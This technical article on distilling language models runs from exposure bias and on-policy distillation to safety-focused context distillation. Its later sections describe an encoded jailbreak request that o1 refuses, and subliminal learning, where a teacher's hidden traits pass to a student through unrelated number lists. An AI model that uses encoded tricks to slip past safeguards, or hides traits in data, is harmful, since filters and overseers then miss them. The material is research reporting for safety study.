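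Good plans help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans, the base model's score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. However, the planner could first explore the code for up to 500 turns, so its plans probably also included what it had found.

### Adapting the harness or the student

The retailer may not need to retrain its student. Its new software could accept the old `lookup_order` call, convert it to the new form and return the result in the old layout. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they executed invalid calls as the actions those calls described. The conversion works only if the software can fill in whatever the old call lacks. Here it would have to find the customer's email address from the order number.

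If translation is impractical, the developer can collect new trajectories in the harness where the student will run. In *DCAS*, 576 trajectories were enough for a gain of 10 points in Claude Code. Doing this early works better. Kim and colleagues trained an agent, then moved it to a more informative harness that listed the valid tools. The agent scored 69.3% with the list added, and 71.5% after further training in the new harness with a fifth of the original budget. An agent that had the list from the start scored 83.2%.

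Either way, the developer should test the student on complete tasks, because it can make individual calls correctly and still fail the task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure for 97% of isolated instructions but completed only 28% of full tasks that used it. About 100 full tasks were enough to rank the tool definitions by difficulty fairly reliably.

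## When the student makes its own mistakes

A student can have the teacher's exact prompt, tools and harness and still face situations its training data does not cover. Suppose the retailer's student has the same refund policy and working lookup tool as the teacher. A customer gives her order number as 48213, but the student types 48231, and the tool returns another customer's order for a toaster delivered in January. The teacher never mistyped an order number, so no training example shows what to do when a lookup returns the wrong product. In every example, the teacher replied to the customer right after the lookup, so the student may do the same and offer her store credit for a toaster she did not order.

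This is exposure bias: the student trained on the teacher's text but now has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

### How errors accumulate

If a student makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

The number of wrong steps depends on whether the student recovers from its mistakes. A student that recovers at once gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong in a 50-step task. A student that gets every step wrong after its first mistake averages 10.9. When the task is twice as long, the first average doubles to 1, while the second more than triples to 37.2.

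Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds for the worst case. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate ε in the situations the teacher reached, then:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound assumes nothing about how the student behaves anywhere else. The chance that the student has gone wrong by step t is at most t × ε, and once it has, every later step may incur the maximum penalty. Adding these chances over T steps gives a total that grows with the square of T. For some problems, the extra penalty does grow this fast.

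The second bound applies to a student with an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. When the teacher can always recover within a step or two, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With 50 steps, a 1% error rate and a u of 2, the second bound on the extra cost is 1, while the first is 25. But some mistakes are permanent, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

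To get a low error rate in the situations the student reaches, a developer has to train it on them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a first student on the teacher's trajectories and lets that student act. The teacher then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new student on everything collected so far, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least one student satisfies the linear bound to within an additive constant. The ε in this guarantee is the lowest error rate that any student of that kind could achieve on the combined data, so DAgger cannot produce a good student from a model too weak to copy the teacher's corrections.

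### How on-policy distillation works

DAgger asks the teacher for a new action. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead scores what the student wrote. The student first writes a complete response. A program then runs the teacher over the same text and records the probability it gives to each token. With p for the teacher and q for the student, the signal for token yᵢ is:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | c, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log q(yᵢ | c, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

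The last step is to update the student, making tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

Suppose the lookup tool returns March 15, but the student writes "Your kettle arrived on March 25". The student gives "25" a probability of 0.3. The teacher, with the same tool result in its context, gives it 0.001, so the signal is ln(0.001/0.3), or −5.7. For the word "arrived", the teacher's probability is 0.85 and the student's is 0.8, so the signal is 0.06. Nearly all of the correction falls on the wrong date. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the reward indicates that the answer was wrong but not where the mistake was.

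Averaged over the student's responses, the total signal is −KL(q‖p). On-policy distillation therefore lowers KL(q‖p), whereas sequence-level distillation lowers KL(p‖q). KL(p‖q) is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher often writes. A small student has to spread its probability widely to avoid this, and *MiniLLM* (2023) argues that it ends up giving probability to poor text that the teacher would never write. KL(q‖p) is large when the student writes something the teacher is unlikely to write. The student can keep it low by concentrating on the teacher's main answers and ignoring the rest.

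Another early paper, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), introduced a general version called GKD. In one test, the teacher and student were the same model, FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had been fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. Students distilled from this teacher did better than it did, and those trained on-policy did best.

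These early methods compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 10,000-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 1.5 billion numbers per model. Developers of reasoning models therefore tend to use only the probability of the token the student wrote, as in the formula above. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and NVIDIA among the companies that do so. This version still needs access to the teacher's probabilities.

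The one-token signal is correct on average but noisy. If the teacher gives a token almost no probability, the signal is very negative and can destabilize training. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal mainly where the two models roughly agree. Elsewhere, the student learns from the teacher's top choices for the next token. The student also practices continuing text that the teacher began. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.3 on three mathematics competitions before training, 46.8 after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.9 with these changes.

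### When the teacher has to continue flawed text

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch for the student but creates one for the teacher, which must now score text it would not have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026).

The problem gets worse as a response gets longer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each response worked as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. When the teacher finished responses that the student had started, its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the student's part got longer, so late in a flawed solution the teacher was hardly better than the student at reaching the right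 answer.

Giving more weight to early tokens mainly speeds up training. In the same paper, it raised a 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points after ten training steps but by only 1.7 points at the end of training. Liu and colleagues use each response only up to the point where the teacher no longer gives some of the student's likely next tokens clearly higher probability than others. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on five benchmarks from 36.8% to 40.1%.

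Wang and colleagues have the teacher restart from before the student's mistake. The student writes a solution step by step while a program checks how probable each step is under the teacher. The minimum allowed probability is lower where the teacher is uncertain. When a step falls below that limit, the program finds the earlier step where the probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a continuation from just before it. The training example keeps the student's wrong steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, to show the student how to notice and fix a mistake. This improved results on reasoning tests by about 3% on average.

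### Student histories with teacher actions

The student may have written two parts of an agent's context. One is the history, which contains its earlier actions and their results, such as the mistyped lookup and the toaster record. The other is the beginning of the current action. By the time the teacher scores the middle of the reply, the student may already have written "I can offer you store credit for".

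*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested all four combinations of teacher and student, varying only which model produced the history and which wrote the current action. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with hidden guidance about each type of task. In every combination, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the current action. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on questions that require data tools (ToolQA), office work (OfficeBench), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

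| History from | Current action from | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.2 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Student | Student | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

Across three models and four environments, student histories with teacher actions had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. In the other two, both on ToolQA, teacher histories with teacher actions led by 0.6 points. When the teacher wrote the actions, student histories beat teacher histories by only about two points on average. Each figure comes from one training run, so the consistency of the result is more persuasive than the size of any single gain. Fully student-generated text was worst in all 12 settings, with a much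 larger deficit of up to 14.4 points.

Gao and colleagues found a reason for both differences. Between 83% and 85% of the student histories they examined contained an earlier uncorrected mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of teacher histories, so student histories gave the teacher far more chances to demonstrate a correction. But when the student had already begun the action, the teacher often could not correct it. For example, if the student has typed half of the wrong order number, even a perfect teacher can only finish the call. With Qwen3-8B, the action was appropriate 80.2% of the time when the teacher wrote all of it, and 56.2% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

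The researchers also tested how well the trained students recovered from errors by starting all four versions of Qwen3-14B from the same flawed histories. The version trained on student histories with teacher actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. The two versions trained on teacher histories had clearly beaten the one trained entirely on student text when starting from scratch, but they did no better than it when starting from flawed histories. A student can therefore score well on ordinary tests and still be weak at recovering from errors.

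Text written entirely by the student was still useful in a mixture. With Qwen3-14B, training on equal parts of all four combinations beat training on the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Results improved further when the fully teacher-written text came mostly in the first half of training and the fully student-written text mostly in the second. A student that already does most things right probably gives the teacher better text to work with.

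These experiments used the teacher's probabilities, but the best single combination does not require them. A closed model can read a student's history and write the next action, and the developer can fine-tune the student on that text. The reviewer in *Harness-Zero* worked in much the same way. The result has not been tested with a larger teacher, whose actions may be harder for the student to imitate.

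### Editing failures in the student's style

In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) describe WebKD, a method in which a closed teacher, GPT-5.5, corrects small web agents through text alone. At each step, an agent writes its reasoning, a plan, the current step number, a note to itself and one browser action. The teacher rewrites the whole response, because fixing only the action would leave the faulty plan and notes in the context for later steps.

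The teacher's corrections then bring in its own way of writing. To measure this, Ishmam and Marino define a perplexity premium. With y* for the teacher's correction and y for the student's own response to the same history, and with both averages taken over tokens:

premium = average of −log q(y*ᵢ) − average of −log q(yᵢ)

If a student's own text averages 0.3 nats per token and the correction averages 1.5, the difference is 1.2 nats, and the correction has about 3.3 times the perplexity. In the experiments, most of the difference came from the reasoning, whose perplexity could be up to ten times that of the student's own text. The actions were much closer to what the student might have written. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the tokens of the corrected action accounted for only a few percent of the loss, so most of the training went into the teacher's wording.

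WebKD begins with ordinary sequence-level distillation on the teacher's successful trajectories. The student then attempts the training tasks, and the developer keeps its failures for the teacher to correct and its successes as samples of its style. For each failure, the teacher finds the earliest step that led to the failure, then rewrites that step and every later one. The teacher's prompt includes the student's samples as a guide to style.

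In one example, the student has bought a bottle of juice and needs to find a cocktail mix next. It clicks a search box, and the teacher replaces the click with a command to return to the shop page. Without the style samples, the teacher also rewrites the plan as a flat list of eight steps. With them, it makes the same correction but keeps the student's nested layout.

Training then gives more weight to the pieces of reasoning that make the student more likely to take the corrected action. To find them, a program deletes one sentence or clause at a time and measures how much the student's probability of that action falls. A second loss term keeps the student's reasoning close to its earlier reasoning but does not constrain the action.

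The table shows success rates on TimeWarp, a benchmark of websites recreated in the styles of different eras of the internet. GPT-5.5 itself scored 70.9%.

| Student | Teacher's successful trajectories | Reinforcement learning | Teacher finishes the failed attempt | WebKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.8 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.4 | 20.7 | 34.3 | 39.8 |

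The gain over the best alternative was 10.7, 8.1 and 5.5 points. It ranged from 3.0 to 10.6 points on versions of the sites that the students had not seen in training. Every student solved less than 8% of the tasks on live websites.

Style seems to account for much of the improvement. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 33.0%, 8.1 points below the full method, when the teacher made the same kind of edits in its own style. With edits in the student's style but an ordinary fine-tuning loss, it scored 36.3%. Asking the student to restyle the teacher's edits in a second pass lowered the score to 25.9%, perhaps because the rewriting damaged the reasoning.

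The choice of editor mattered even more. The score was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the editor, 2.9 points above reinforcement learning, and 26.9% with Qwen3.8 27B, 3.5 points below it. A developer with a different teacher may therefore not get a ten-point gain. The method also has a logical gap, because the corrected steps do not form a run that reached the goal. The teacher rewrites each later step in response to the page that the student saw in its failed attempt, even though the first correction would have led to a different page.

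### Better-tuned off-policy training

The evidence so far suggests that a student should learn from at least some of the situations its own outputs lead to. However, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from comparing it with poorly tuned alternatives.

The researchers trained specialist teachers with reinforcement learning, all starting from the student's own checkpoint, and then combined the teachers' skills in one student. One set of teachers covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered household tasks, online shopping and database queries. They tuned each distillation method separately and kept only the teachers' successful trajectories.

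With Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning recovered 98.2% of the teachers' combined gains on the first set and 99.0% on the second. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. Results were similar for three other models, and neither method was consistently better on the skills the teachers had learned. But supervised fine-tuning took 26 GPU-hours on the first set and 18 on the second, while on-policy training took 383 and 416, about 15 and 23 times as many. These figures exclude the compute for the teachers' trajectories, which a developer generates once and can reuse in many training runs.

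Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons. The table gives scores for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on-policy distillation, first as published and then after they tuned both methods and filtered the SFT data.

| Task and student | SFT, published | On-policy, published | SFT, tuned | On-policy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions, SmolLM3-3B | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
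| School mathematics, Gemma 2B | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| Household tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Mathematics with Python, Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation still leads in every row, but the largest gap shrinks from 34.3 points to 2.8. Some of the original baselines had avoidable problems. In the Gemma comparison, the released code computed the SFT loss on the prompt as well as the response and used the same learning rate for both methods. In the household tasks, the training software's default format trained on only the agent's last message. A reproduction that included training on every action scored 65.7 before any further tuning. Three of the four repeated tests used the test benchmarks to choose settings, which is a weakness, but they did this for both methods.

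Varying the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, changed the SFT validation score by up to 11.3 points. The best rates for the off-policy methods were about five times those for the on-policy ones, so a comparison that uses one rate for both will usually put one of them at a disadvantage. Discarding unsuccessful trajectories raised recovery by about seven points under SFT but by less than two under the on-policy methods.

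Kimi K3 and GLM-5 used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models, while Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used supervised fine-tuning on teachers' trajectories.

### When low loss on the teacher's text is enough

The analysis in Xie and colleagues explains how off-policy training can work despite exposure bias. Let L be the KL divergence from teacher to student over whole trajectories, which is the average sum of the token-level divergences on the teacher's text. A standard inequality limits the difference in how often the two models succeed:

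|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L/2)

Suppose the teacher always takes a single action at each step and the student gives that action a probability of 0.99. Over 50 steps, L is 50 × −ln 0.99, or 0.50 nats, so the student's success rate can be at most 50 points below the teacher's. If any mistake ruins the task, the true gap is about 40 points. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which applies to the number of wrong steps, because that number can keep growing after a pass-or-fail task has already failed.

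The guarantee is useful only when the student matches the teacher very closely. It ensures a gap of less than 10 points only if L is below 0.02 nats for the entire trajectory, and at 2 nats or more it allows a gap of any size. The two models must also have the same context, because an imitation gap would keep L high. A developer also can't calculate L from the teacher's text alone.

L can approach zero only if the teacher is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's behavior. For realizable teachers, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that training on log-probabilities, as supervised fine-tuning does, needs no more data in the worst case than methods like DAgger.

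Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The teacher was realizable because it was the same network with different weights. Supervised fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. When a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, taught school mathematics instead, supervised fine-tuning left the student well short of its teacher. That experiment did not test on-policy distillation from the stronger model, so it does not show whether on-policy training would have done better.

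Zhang and colleagues prove that when the teacher is not realizable, off-policy training can fail even on a single-step task, where errors cannot accumulate. Suppose a teacher solves a problem with a clever shortcut in 99 of 100 responses and with a longer, simpler method in the remaining one. If a small student can learn only the simpler method, about ten of every 1,000 responses are useful to it. On-policy training can do better because the student writes the simpler solutions itself, and the teacher only has to give higher probability to the better responses among those the student can produce. However, Zhan and colleagues' teacher sometimes favored the student's incorrect solution over its correct one.

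### What would reconcile the findings

Realizability, or whether the student is able to represent the teacher's policy, explains much of the difference in how well off-policy training works. Xie and colleagues' main experiments used teachers trained from the student's own checkpoint, and off-policy training did as well as on-policy training. In WebKD, a frontier model taught students with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and training on the teacher's own trajectories left them more than 40 points behind.

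But another experiment from Xie and colleagues fits this pattern less well. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers, which should have been harder for it to represent. On the agent tasks, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains and on-policy distillation only 73.3%. On other benchmarks, however, the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points and the on-policy student 3.3. A small student can apparently match a larger teacher on a narrow set of tasks but lose some of its other abilities in the process. Reversed exposure bias may also have limited the on-policy student, since a larger teacher has to score text that differs more from its own.

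Gao and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Xie and colleagues', because fully student-generated text did so badly even though teacher and student shared a checkpoint. Tuning could explain part of this, since Gao and colleagues used one learning rate for all four combinations with each model, and on-policy methods seem to need a lower one. But tuning cannot explain why the teacher's actions were less appropriate after the student started badly, because that measurement involved no training. The two studies agree better about the teacher's own trajectories, which came within about two points of the best single combination on average.

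An experiment could settle this by training the same student with two teachers, one trained from the student's own checkpoint and one much larger. It would compare training on teacher trajectories, on student histories with teacher actions, and on text written entirely by the student, with each method tuned separately. It would also measure L on new teacher trajectories and test whether the students recover when started from flawed histories. If a close fit to the teacher is what matters, the three methods should perform about equally where L is low and differ where it is high.

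The retailer can sensibly start with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful conversations, with a proper search for the learning rate. It can then run the student and see where conversations go wrong. If a failure starts with a slip such as the mistyped order number, the teacher can write the next action after it, perhaps an apology and a second lookup. The retailer can add that action to the training file without access to the teacher's probabilities.

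## Teaching safe behaviour with a prompted teacher

In safety training, developers sometimes give the teacher written safety instructions, then train the student on the teacher's responses with those instructions removed. A safety prompt works only while it is in the context, and a company that builds a product on the model may leave it out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim as getting the model to respond without a safety prompt as it would with one.

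The retailer might want this too. If its policy forbids giving one customer's address to another, the student should follow that rule even when a fault in the harness drops the system prompt. The rule is the same in every conversation, so hiding it from the student creates no imitation gap.

### The helpful, honest and harmless prompt

Context distillation began with an experiment of this kind at Anthropic, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. With this "HHH prompt" (for helpful, honest and harmless) in its context, a model trained only on general text behaved like an assistant. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompt still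 made larger models better at picking the harmless response in tests.

Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations would not have the same effect as putting them in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns to count, but doesn't predict that a new text will start with 64. Fine-tuning on a prompt makes the model more likely to generate that prompt, but the developer wants the model to write as if the prompt were in its context.

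They therefore trained the student to match the prompted teacher. With C for the prompt, X for a piece of ordinary text, p for the teacher and q for the student, the loss is:

L = KL(p(X | C) ‖ q(X))

Half of the text was general training data, and half was questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. A 52-billion-parameter teacher processed each passage with the HHH prompt in front of it. The training targets were the teacher's probabilities for its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with all other tokens grouped into a 51st category. Students of several sizes then learned to match these probabilities without the prompt. The teacher wrote none of the training text, so this was token-level distillation, not sequence-level.

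On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something. People preferred the full prompt of 14 conversations to a prompt with only one by a similar margin.

Askell and colleagues also found that prompting and distillation reduced toxic text by similar amounts, compared with the plain model. But in that test, only the prompted and distilled models received a request for a non-toxic completion. The two methods can be compared with each other, but some of their advantage over the plain model may come from that request.

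The paper warns that a prompt may teach a model only to seem honest, for example by implying that it can book a flight. A student trained without the prompt would have the same problem, much as students of tool-using teachers learned to write as if they had looked something up.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used sequence-level distillation to teach safety rules to its o-series reasoning models. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) classifies the method as context distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

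OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training request, it puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt, and the model reasons about those rules before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the system prompt and fine-tunes the original model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the scoring model to provide the reward.

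Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers to reward or imitate, so the trained model never saw the rules themselves. Here the reasoning refers to the rules, so they become part of the text that the student learns to write. With x for the request, t for the reasoning and a for the answer, the fine-tuning loss is:

L = −log q(t | x) − log q(a | x, t)

The specification is missing from both terms, but by the time the student writes the answer, it has already stated the relevant rule in its reasoning. The hidden text varies with the type of request, which the student can usually infer from the request. If it recalls the wrong rule, it will probably base its answer on that rule, just as the retailer's student offered store credit because of a delivery date it had invented.

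In an example from OpenAI, a user encodes a request for a payment method that the police cannot trace and asks the model to reply without showing the decoded message. With no policy text in its prompt, o1 decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, recognizes the encoding as a trick, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also reports that the training generalized well to situations unlike those in the data. But o1 differs from those models in many ways, including its long reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on text from a prompted teacher.

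### Later evidence on generalization

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method across different models, using seven open reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses on the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer. A weak teacher also damaged the student's other abilities. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after training on a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning.

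The students' safety was also unreliable. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the students responded safely more than half the time to many requests they had initially answered unsafely. The unsafe responses often contained safety reasoning too.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace these failures to the student's original model. On unsafe responses, the trained student's token probabilities were closer to the original model's. So from the eight responses, they picked the one for which the trained and original models' internal states differed most. This cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but lowered scores in school mathematics by 8% and general knowledge by 11%.

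The selection method works, but that doesn't prove where the unsafe behaviour comes from. The training data contained only responses that had passed a safety filter, so a response unlike that data, whatever its cause, would tend to look more like the original model's responses.

The students might also have learned when to refuse without learning to apply the rules. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment. A simple classifier used each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its accuracy was 76% to 88%, giving refusals and non-refusals equal weight, where guessing would score 50%. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always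 led to the same decision.

Deciding early can be fine, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But if the models were weighing the rules, reasoning should have helped them with difficult cases. Instead, turning it on made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made the other three models refuse fewer of both. Ri and colleagues also tested several methods of safety training, which mostly increased refusals without making the reasoning more influential. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI compared o1 with other models, not with o1 answering without reasoning. But they suggest that a trace full of policy language is poor evidence that the policy determined the answer.

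Safe behavior may also fail to carry over from chat to agents. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training used conversations without tools. When Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, harmful behavior in its agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. Anthropic also warns that training directly on situations like those in a test can improve the test result without generalizing further. This work used reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about distillation. Still, the harness experiments showed a similar dependence on the training context, so a developer distilling safe behavior would do well to vary the student's prompts and tools.

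### Borrowed names and refusals

A student can also learn things nobody meant to teach it. If a teacher always gives its own name and developer when asked, the student can learn that answer as easily as it learns a fixed refund policy. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls the result self-identification confusion, where a model claims to be a different model when asked about its identity.

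In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named an organization other than their developer at least once. Five claimed to be from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some made more than one of these claims. The paper suggests that text from these companies' models is common in fine-tuning data. A wrong name does not prove that a model is a distilled copy, because the web also contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name. A developer can remove such answers from the training file or change the name in them to the student's.

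Refusals could pass to the student in the same way. Suppose the retailer instructs its teacher not to discuss other shops' prices. The student learns to decline such questions and keeps declining them after the retailer drops the rule. Some refusals depend on the teacher's tools. A teacher without web access may correctly reply that it cannot check today's news, and a student with a search tool may copy the reply.

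The evidence for copied refusals is weaker. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 had safety training, but DeepSeek documents none for the two students. They could have learned to refuse from R1's responses or from the Llama and Qwen models they were built on. The imitation experiments of Gudibande and colleagues give more direct evidence, since their LLaMA students became less toxic after training on ChatGPT's conversations. A better test would be to train copies of one model on text from teachers with different refusal rules.

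### Traits in unrelated data

Removing names and refusals from the data may not be enough. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher that preferred a particular animal wrote lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a properly formatted list, but a student trained on the remaining lists still acquired the teacher's preference, an effect called subliminal learning.

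Cloud and colleagues found in their tests that the effect did not pass between models that started from different random weights. They also argued theoretically that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, even when the output is unrelated to the trait. These findings suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

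Tang and colleagues found that it isn't, although it helps a great deal. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small open model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, had the teachers continue lists of random numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of these continuations. Control students trained on numbers from the original model, which had not been given the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

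| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students generated, transfer between different models was common, and a shared base model gave no consistent advantage.

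Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched these frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in a larger model, so the signal may take different forms in different models. A filter that looks for mentions of animals would miss all of these forms, because the lists contain only numbers.

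### Changing the student's prompt

If a student learns best from text in the context where the teacher wrote it, changing that context might keep the student from picking up unwanted traits. Tang and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 paper. Each teacher prompt had a short introduction, such as "Here is a number sequence:", followed by 10 to 20 random numbers to continue. They trained one student on the full prompts and the teacher's continuations, and another on the same continuations with only the introduction as the prompt. They did this for 102 teachers that preferred dogs, with four lengths of training. All the teachers and students were versions of Pythia-160M. The table gives the average increase in the probability of "dog" over control students, in percentage points.

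| Passes over the data | Full prompt | Random numbers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 28.1 | 13.4 |

Removing the numbers roughly halved the transfer. They were random and contained no information about dogs, so seeing the teacher's context must make the preference easier for the student to learn.

Removing the random numbers from the prompts is a weak safeguard. At least 95 of the 102 teachers still passed on some of the preference at every length of training, and ten passes without the numbers had a larger effect than two passes with them. A student that had seen its training data in a different order did not acquire the preference even with the full prompts, so that test could not show whether removing the numbers helps.

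The experiment also differs from safety training in where the teacher's behavior comes from. The teachers' preference was in their weights, and the researchers removed only some random numbers from the student's prompt. In deliberative alignment, the developer removes the instructions that produce the behavior and expects the student to learn it anyway. The number lists also did not teach a useful skill, so the experiment cannot show whether a prompt mismatch blocks unwanted traits more than it blocks what the developer wants the student to learn.

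When the teacher is just the student with a safety prompt, they have the same weights, so the student already has any trait those weights carry. The risk of passing on unwanted traits is greater when a developer has trained the teacher further, as with specialist teachers built from the student's own checkpoint. These teachers are among the easiest to distill, but in the number experiments, unwanted preferences also transferred most strongly when teacher and student shared a base model. Checking the teacher's behavior first will catch only some problems. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed them. A developer needs to know how the teacher was trained, and to test the student for traits that never appear in its training data.
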